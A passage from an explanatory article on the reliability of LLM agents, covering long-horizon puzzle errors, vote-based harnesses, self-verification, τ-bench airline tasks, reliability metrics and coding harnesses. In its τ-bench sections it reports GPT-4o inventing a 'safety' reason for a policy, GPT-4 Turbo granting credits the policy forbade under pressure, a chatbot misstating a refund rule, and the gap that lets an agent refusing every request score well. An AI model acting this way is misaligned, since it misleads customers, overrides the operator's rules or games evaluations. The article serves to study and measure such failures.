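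Lawsen's most useful experiment was to ask for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short function that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate, but the result is easy to believe because this program is a standard textbook exercise. The models knew the method but failed when they had to write out hundreds of moves themselves.

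Apple's researchers reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that letting a model use tools would be like letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the model without its tools when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Judging the model with its tools makes more sense for someone who just needs a correct answer. But a tool helps only if the model can turn the task into a program, and a famous puzzle is about the easiest kind of task to program.

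Apple's main measurement has held up, since models did fail to write out long solutions even when they had enough room and the right procedure. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker, because the same models could write a program that produces the whole solution. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and still reports a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks.

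### Why long runs go wrong

A sudden drop in accuracy can come from small errors that build up gradually. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked models for the first c moves of the puzzle with ten disks. They labelled the disks in a random order, so a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models an easy rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and counts the zeros at the end. No zeros means the smallest disk, one zero means the next smallest, and so on. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, which has two zeros at the end, so the model moves the third smallest disk.

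Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, but it followed a smooth curve. Raju and Netrapalli explain the curve by assuming that the weights a model gives to earlier tokens through attention are always slightly off. These small errors tend to push in the same direction, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the task. The model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. In a simple version of their formula, the chance of a perfect answer is

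1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. If a model gets 50 moves right 98% of the time, this formula gives 62% for 100 moves and 22% for 200. If each move instead had the same independent chance of error, the figures would be 96% and 92%.

The formula also fitted most of the other tasks the researchers tried, such as reversing a list and multiplying numbers. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers made the model use a single method, the formula fitted again. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without the model losing any ability at a particular length.

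The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how much small differences in the error rate per step matter. They measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the error rate per step that would produce each length if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
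|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 could manage a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. A test of single steps would hardly show this difference, because all four models would score above 99.8%. Written reasoning also made a large difference. When Sinha and colleagues told models to answer directly, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six steps. Adding numbers is unusually simple, however, and a model can add them in any order, which isn't true of moves in a puzzle.

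Models can also do worse because they see their own earlier mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from that of length. When all the earlier answers in a conversation were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell when the researchers planted errors in those answers, and making the model bigger didn't solve the problem. This is probably because models learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

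The Qwen3 reasoning models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier answers helped models without such reasoning, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

### A million moves without an error

A harness can keep earlier mistakes out of the model's context by starting a new call for every move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the 20-disk puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Each call received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The harness then passed that position to the next call.

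MAKER asked for each move repeatedly, counting each response as a vote, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It threw out any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. The error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once a response passed roughly 700 tokens.

To see how much the votes help, suppose there are only two competing answers. Each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

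p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w.

The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Because this ratio doesn't depend on w, it is the same for every such pair, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins. Turning the odds into a probability gives

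1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99. The table applies this to the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% |
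| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

When p is well above one half, reaching a lead of k votes on a move takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 votes for a lead of four at p = 0.99. The whole run therefore needs a little over four million calls instead of one million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so at p = 0.99 a puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead one vote larger for the same reliability.

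Voting works much less well on long answers, because two long answers rarely agree on everything. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call. If the model gets each move right with probability 0.99, their formula implies that a run with 1,000 moves per call costs about 23,000 times as much as a run with one move per call. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on a total that depended on many additions.

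For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its error rate was low enough for a lead of three votes to suffice for choosing each move. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It settled the great majority of them in the first few votes, although one took 18 rounds. More advanced reasoning models did not have much lower error rates on single moves, so they would have cost thousands of dollars more for little benefit.

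An ordinary program can solve the Tower of Hanoi almost instantly, without a language model. The experiment shows that a harness can complete a million-step task using a model with an error rate far above one in a million, provided someone has already worked out how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into moves. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models had to work out how to divide the task themselves.

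### When the votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that each call is a fresh chance to get the move right. Suppose that on one move the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting then makes things worse, because it favours the more common answer. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the right one wins only 16% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, less than 2%. One such move is enough to ruin a run, even if the model is nearly perfect on all the others.

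Meyerson and colleagues found mild signs of correlated errors. If errors had been independent, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves in the run. They found noticeably more such moves when they accepted long or badly formatted responses, and discarding those responses removed some of the shared errors. For tasks where this isn't enough, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

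Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the problem is much worse in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. Two sets of n pieces have to swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves, yet o4-mini never completed it, even when a move had to lead by three votes to be accepted.

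Different models struggled with different moves, so mixing models might help. Pushkin and Abbé instead had a single model look further ahead. When the votes on a move are split, their harness prompts the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote among the proposed moves. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, so looking ahead can expose it. This method raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. But it can't catch a mistake that appears in every vote, because the extra check runs only when the votes are split.

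Voting could help with a long list of small decisions, such as the year-end leave list for 100 employees. If the model is right on 99% of entries and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of producing a perfect list without voting. Repeating each entry in separate calls until one answer leads by two votes would raise that chance to 99%. This would work well against occasional slips in counting months. But if the model usually misreads 31 December as the deadline for taking leave, the wrong answer will win the vote for everyone the misreading affects.

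### Checking by the model or by a simulator

Another way to catch mistakes is to check the finished answer. The easiest checker to set up is the model that wrote it, but early results were discouraging. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often fail to repair their own reasoning without useful outside information, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) recounts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that GPT-4 did worse on several puzzles and planning problems when it criticised its own answers, but better when an exact program checked them.

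Kambhampati and colleagues based their proposed design on that contrast. The model suggests a complete plan, a set of programs tests it, and the harness sends any faults back to the model for another attempt. In the seven-disk example above, the simulator would report that move 23 puts disk 5 on disk 3. The loop ends when the plan passes every test or the harness stops requesting new attempts. The programs don't have to find the answer, as the solver does in the systems that translate company rules.

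The programs guarantee that any accepted plan obeys the rules they encode, but they can't guarantee that the model will ever suggest such a plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), which applied the design to travel and scheduling problems, makes the same distinction. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, so ten independent attempts would include a correct solution about 87% of the time, and the simulator would recognise it. R1's accuracy collapsed at nine disks, so trying again would achieve very little unless the feedback improved its answers.

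Checking each move as the model makes it would stop illegal moves sooner, but it wouldn't ensure progress. Any position in the Tower of Hanoi allows at most three legal moves, and some of them lead backwards. The two copies of Gemini that went back and forth would have passed this check. A harness could also easily detect repeated positions.

In real planning, someone has to write the checks, such as a program that verifies that a trip stays within budget and that each flight leaves after the previous one lands. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the model can also help describe the problem and fill in missing requirements. This saves work, but a mistake in the description can lead the programs to enforce the wrong rules. The same formalisation gap affects company policies.

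Models have become better at checking themselves since the early studies, but the improvement depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) compared the gains from self-correction with ratings of how much reasoning each task needed and how easily its answers could be checked. Gains were larger on tasks that scored highly on either measure. Self-correction worked very well on satisfiability problems, where checking an answer only requires putting the values into each formula. It made almost no difference or lowered accuracy on tasks that needed little reasoning and had answers that were hard to check.

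By this standard, the Tower of Hanoi is poorly suited to self-checking. To check a list of 1,023 moves, a model has to track the disks through every move, which is much the same work that caused its mistakes when it wrote the list. If it follows each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets through the whole list without an error only 36% of the time. The simulator checks every move without error.

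Training can make a model better at checking its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge whether solutions were right. They became much better at judging their own solutions and those of other models, and they used fewer tokens to solve problems. Checking more often is less useful. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that much of the rechecking in reasoning models is redundant and corrects little. Apple's researchers had seen something similar on easy puzzles, where models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

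A sensible harness would therefore use an exact program to check every rule that someone can write down reliably, and use the model's own checks only for the rest. For example, a travel plan might satisfy every rule about dates and money but include a 5 a.m. train after a midnight arrival. A model could easily notice that, even if nobody had written a rule against it.

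## Customer service agents that must follow a policy

An airline's chatbot can cancel the wrong trip or give a refund that isn't owed. The facts that determine what it should do are bounded, because they are all in the airline's written policy and its booking records. The task is hard because customers explain what they want a little at a time, and the agent changes the records along the way. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test of such agents, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that sells them.

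### One booking from start to finish

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks and a made-up database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each task a second model, originally GPT-4, plays a customer by following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has the policy in its context and can use 13 tools, six of which change the database.

One of the customers, Mia Li, wants the cheapest one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May that leaves at 11 a.m. or later. Li has three bags, doesn't want insurance, and hopes to pay with two travel certificates, worth $100 and $250. If the airline accepts only one, Li prefers to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The policy allows only one certificate per reservation and gives gold members like Li three free bags in economy.

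GPT-4o handled the request as follows:

1. It looked up Li's profile, which lists the gold membership, the certificates and the cards.
2. It searched for direct flights and found two, both too early.
3. It searched for connecting flights. Two of the four left after 11 a.m., for $255 and $261, and Li chose the cheaper one.
4. When Li asked to use both certificates, it replied that only one was allowed. Li agreed to pay $250 by certificate and $5 by card.
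5. It called the booking tool with those payments, three bags, no baggage fee and no insurance.

A program then compares the database with the one the answer key would produce. The two must be identical, so an agent that charged Li for a bag would fail. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain figures, which the program looks for in the messages.

This scoring is fast and needs no judge, but it can miss mistakes. The policy requires the agent to get an explicit yes before it changes a booking, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that skips this step can still pass. GPT-4o also told Li that the limit of one certificate was "for safety reasons". The policy gives that reason for a different rule, that payment methods must already be in the customer's profile. The invented reason did no harm here, and the run counted as a success.

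To measure how much agents relied on the policy, Yao and colleagues removed it from the context. GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. On similar tasks for an online shop, it fell only from 61% to 57%. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a model can do well without relying on them much. The airline tasks are a better test of whether a model follows the document it was given.

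### Why an average misleads

An airline gets the same request from many customers, so it matters whether an agent that handles the request correctly once will do so every time. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. The chance that it succeeds on a task eight times in a row, its pass^8, is 0.9^8, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or 58%.

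For a given average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when the model is equally likely to succeed at every task. It is highest, and equal to the average, when the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. GPT-4o averaged 61% on the shop tasks. If it had been equally good at every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The measured figure was just under 25%, so GPT-4o must have nearly always succeeded at a fair number of the tasks.

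Estimating pass^k takes some care. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. They then average this over the tasks. For an agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. Simply raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59%. That shortcut comes out too high on average, because a lucky run of successes raises the result more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

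### When the answer key is wrong

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in nearly half of the original airline tasks, including answers that broke the airline's policy and instructions that could lead to more than one outcome. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, but the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would fail the task.

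Their list left 26 of the 50 tasks without known errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the tasks separately and found faults in 25. Removing these raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

The audit probably missed some faults. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every model failed. This is a good way to find answer keys that reject correct work, but it tends to miss keys that accept bad work, because many models will pass the tasks with those keys.

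*Veritas* (2026) describes a fault of that second sort in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, usually because the agent should refuse the request or only give information. The check can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing, so an agent that refused every request would score very well on these tasks.

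Answer keys written by experts have similar problems. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested models on research calculations in theoretical physics. At first they marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent failures will come from errors in the key, since even an agent that makes no mistakes will fail a task whose key is wrong.

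The successors to τ-bench are also harder in some ways. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer also has tools in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, so the agent has to talk the customer through a repair. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, τ³-bench (2026) adds voice calls and banking tasks in which the agent must look things up, and corrects more than 75 earlier tasks.

Because of these changes, a score means little unless the version of the test is given. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, uses the test to compare the companies that run the models rather than the models' ability. GPT-5.1 was about a year old by then, so its lead suggests that the test no longer separates the best models well.

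### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models did the 26 sound airline tasks and answered 165 questions from GAIA, which tests how well general assistants browse the web, read files and combine what they find.

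The four dimensions come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show that a system fails rarely and in ways they understand.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task have the same result, involve similar actions, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy a model keeps when requests are reworded, tools fail or data formats change |
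| Predictability | How well a model's stated confidence matches its actual success |
| Safety | How often a model breaks a rule, and how much harm this could do |

The main measure of consistency starts with p, the share of a task's five runs that succeed. The variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

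1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the fraction of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. With only five runs, a model with a 50% chance of success on each run would still score 0.2 on average, because some tasks would have the same outcome in every run by chance.

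By design, the formula scores steady failure as highly as steady success. A model that improves from 10% to 90% on every task ends with the same consistency score it started with, 0.64, although its score would have been much lower halfway through. On Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the 26 airline tasks, part of the researchers' online dashboard, an agent with 32% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, and one with 79% accuracy has only 0.50. The page may predate a correction to the formula. An airline would prefer the second agent, so it should look at pass^k as well.

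To measure predictability, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the model's success rate, so a well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

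### What improved over two years

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The structured tools and narrow range of correct actions may make the airline tasks easier to do the same way each time.

Rule-following improved the most clearly. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The agents on the dashboard broke a rule in 1% to 33% of tasks, most commonly by making wrong charges and refunds. GPT-4o judged whether a rule had been broken, although it is weaker than most of the models it was judging. That weakness matters less here because spotting a wrong refund in a finished conversation is much easier than handling the conversation, but it would still be better to have people check a sample of the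 verdicts.

Calibration also improved, especially in Claude models, but on the airline tasks much of the improvement may come from higher accuracy. The least and most accurate agents on the dashboard were right 32% and 83% of the time, and their calibration scores were 0.39 and 0.93. If they had claimed to be 95% sure every time, they would have scored 0.37 and 0.88, only slightly lower. The researchers' plots show severe overconfidence on the airline tasks, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models.

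An airline that wants to pass doubtful cases to its staff needs agents with good discrimination, but the agents tested did poorly on this measure. Discrimination improved somewhat on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse. Five of the 13 agents on the dashboard score below 0.5. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the airline tasks on which a model was most confident, accuracy rose noticeably only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and not by much. For most of these models, asking "are you sure?" is therefore nearly useless for filtering out doubtful cases.

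Consistency improved little, even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Models mostly chose the same types of action on each run but took them in a different order. The order seldom matters for lookups, but it matters a lot if the agent cancels a booking before checking that the replacement flight has a seat.

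### Tool faults and reworded requests

On the dashboard, 12 of 13 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only six did when requests were reworded with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation, much like messages typed on a phone. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA, probably because a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead the model to a completely different search. When handling a booking, the model can call only a limited number of tools.

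This contrast is weaker than it looks because the fault test was mild. The harness gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode it then retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore end in a lasting error. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no lasting errors in about four tasks out of five.

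Some of the rewordings, which GPT-4o wrote, may also have changed the request. One published example turns "3 checked bags" into "a few bags with me", which could equally mean hand luggage. That example comes from a different setting than the main results, but a similar error there would count against an agent that had understood the customer correctly.

Customers who argue are a harder test for an agent than customers who misspell words. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy didn't allow. Real customers would soon discover this weakness and tell each other about it.

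### Would a better model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers only two benchmarks, and each airline task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. They used one harness for each benchmark, and another might have given quite different results. Harnesses can also be faulty. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had to discard all their results from one τ-bench harness after its logs showed that it leaked data.

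How the researchers combine their measures is also debatable. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because a high average could hide a rare disaster. Consistency counts for a third of the total, although someone who wants ideas for an advertising campaign would want different ones each time. The researchers reply that users can choose their own weights, which is reasonable but makes the overall trend less informative. The measures themselves may also explain part of the slow improvement, since most models already scored near the maximum for handling tool faults, and outcome consistency can fall while a model goes from failing at a task to succeeding.

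Rabanser and colleagues answer the more basic objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway. They say this is true only of a model that is never wrong, and they expect researchers to keep moving on to harder tasks, on which models will still make mistakes.

The strength of this reply depends on the model's accuracy. With an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, so consistency matters a lot. At 99% the range is 92% to 99%, and at 99.9% it is 99.2% to 99.9%, so measuring consistency separately adds very little. For routine requests, then, the objection may well be right. Robustness still needs its own test, because even a perfect score on one set of polite, well-spelled requests doesn't show how a model will handle a customer who lies about having been promised an upgrade.

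### Stopping a wrong action before it happens

An airline can guard against an agent's mistakes without waiting for better models, since most of the agent's actions can't do any damage. Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14–18% of steps change the database. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. This is partly because the scoring compares databases, so it can't penalise a harmless lookup. But wrong changes also lose a real airline money, so it makes sense to concentrate the checks on changes.

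The SABER harness uses a second model to describe each proposed change in plain words and ask the customer to confirm it. It also reminds the main model of the relevant rules just before the change and keeps old parts of the conversation from cluttering the context. On the airline tasks, SABER raised the score of Qwen3-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, by 28% in relative terms.

Asking the customer to confirm is a good way to catch a wrong date or a misunderstood request, but it won't catch a refund that the customer isn't entitled to, because the customer will say yes.

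The airline can prevent that by putting the rule in the tool. In τ-bench, the booking system already rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But the policy warns the agent that the system doesn't check the rules on cancellations, which allow a customer to cancel in these cases:

- The customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The ticket is in business class.
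- The customer has travel insurance and a reason that it covers, such as illness or bad weather.

A program could check nearly all of this against the booking records before it allows a cancellation. The model or a member of staff would have to assess only the customer's reason. Checking a tool call is easier than using a solver to check a chatbot's answers against company rules, because the call already names the reservation and the action in a fixed format, so nobody has to translate the agent's sentences into logic. Programmers still have to translate the policy into code correctly and update the program when the policy changes.

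Such a check can't help a customer whom the agent wrongly turns away, because a refusal involves no tool call for the booking system to reject. To find these cases, the airline could have people review a sample of refusals, or run the same program whenever a customer asks to cancel and compare its result with the agent's reply.

### Who pays for a wrong statement

An agent can also do harm without changing the database. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Rabanser and colleagues recount, a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a family funeral. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Relying on this, the customer bought a full-price ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow one after travel.

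Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it would apply equally to a much better model.

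Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring predictability would have exposed the problem, since the chatbot gave no sign of doubt. That would help only if the chatbot was less confident when it was wrong, which was seldom true of the models they tested on the airline tasks. A more direct test would have been to ask the chatbot about each rule in the policy and compare its answers with the text.

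τ-bench could easily miss an error like this one. The chatbot changed no records, and the benchmark's program checks messages only for figures that should be there, not for false statements. For questions about policy, a safer harness would show the customer the relevant passage word for word, next to the chatbot's explanation. The customer in this case would then have seen the rule against refunds after travel before buying the ticket.

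## One coding model in different harnesses, judged by tests

A repository, the folder that holds a program's source code, usually includes tests, which are short programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The code and tests form a bounded set of facts that determine what the program does now and part of what it should do. An agent can run the tests after every change to check its work automatically.

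Suppose Ana's firm uses a program to decide who may carry leave over, and it wrongly approves her. A developer reports the fault and writes a test that passes only if the program answers "no" for someone who joined on 1 September. A coding agent has to change the program so that this test passes and the older tests still do. SWE-bench Verified, probably the most widely quoted benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks like this from open-source projects, and SWE-bench Pro is a newer set. In both, the agent can't see the tests that decide its score.

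### What a coding harness does

A model can only write text, so the harness carries out every action. It first sends the model standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the fault report. The model replies with a command, for example to search the code for "probation". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then writes its next command, and this continues until it writes that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or text.

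Harnesses differ in how much they add to this loop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three widely used ones. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, along with longer instructions. The instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code, and the harness sends them again at every step. Over 100 steps, that comes to 80,000 tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 1.66 million for Claude Code, although model providers charge much less for text they have just processed.

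A search or a test run can print thousands of lines, and every printout stays in the conversation. When the conversation no longer fits in the context window, mini-SWE-agent stops, while Claude Code and OpenCode condense the earlier part and continue. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a more mechanical method. Lewis's harness, Yuj, leaves the conversation unchanged until it fills half the window. After that, Yuj shows the model the four newest results in full but only the beginning and end of older ones, and the permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles. In one run, Yuj showed the model 512 characters of a 26,684-character printout and kept the full version on file.

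Hu and colleagues added one part at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested each version on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Condensing old text saved more than half the input tokens but lowered the scores of two strong models by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements and debugging details the models needed later. The largest gains, 5.9 and 4.5 points, came from using helper agents that start with an empty history and have specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Helpers with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores.

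Part of the benefit came from better-judged exploration. In one task, the agent in the plain harness ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, used much of its budget on details, and passed 25% of the tests. With all the extra parts, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the agent in the plain harness ran the original program only three times before it started to write. With the extra parts, it ran the program 45 times first.

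A harness can also step in when a run stalls. Yuj looks for simple patterns in the record, such as the same command failing in the same way several times, and then tells the model to try something else. Deciding when to stop is harder, because a model that reports success may be wrong. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of models small enough for a single 8 GB card, argues that a harness should accept such reports only from a model that is usually right. Stopping too early is worse than stopping too late, because it loses the whole task rather than just time.

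The harness affects how a run fails as well as how often. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. In Goose, a stuck model tended to stop without committing to a wrong solution. In OpenHands, it more often submitted plausible but wrong work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode it more often ran out of time. The pattern was much the same for both models, so a developer who switches harness may have to look for a different kind of failure.

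### Why the estimates disagree

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models in SEAL scored within 4.9 points of one another, so in this case changing the harness affected the score more than changing the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that a score for a model alone means little. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and the two setups differed in many ways.

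Liu and Han found almost no difference between harnesses for a newer Claude model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

One reason for such different results is chance. Most studies run each combination of model and harness once, but the same model in the same harness solves somewhat different tasks each time. Liu and Han measured this by rerunning seven models with nothing changed. A rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did switching to another harness. Switching to another model changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, a difference that would have passed a standard significance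 test on that run alone.

Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Where they had enough tasks, most differences between two harnesses were within 5 points, and the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models was within 2 points.

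The gap between the best and worst harness also grows by chance as more harnesses are compared. If seven equally good harnesses each had a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest scores would be about 4 points apart on average. This matters for the broadest comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, once each, on 274 office and programming tasks, with another 26 tasks that involve images or other media. For nine of the models, the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on the 274 tasks. When the researchers picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest, the average score was practically the same as with one harness for all models, but the share of tasks fully completed rose by about 2.6 points.

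The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. That gap is too large to be luck, and Yao and colleagues traced some of the failures to problems with tools. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can have a similar effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% through a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% through a full one. Zhang and colleagues report that, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of repair tasks in SWE-agent, a harness designed for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness.

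The harness also matters a great deal when the model's context window is nearly full. Lewis gave Qwen3.6, a model that runs on local hardware, the same 169 tasks with three sizes of context window. One version of Yuj kept all old output in full and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old output, responded to stalls and guarded against a few predictable command errors.

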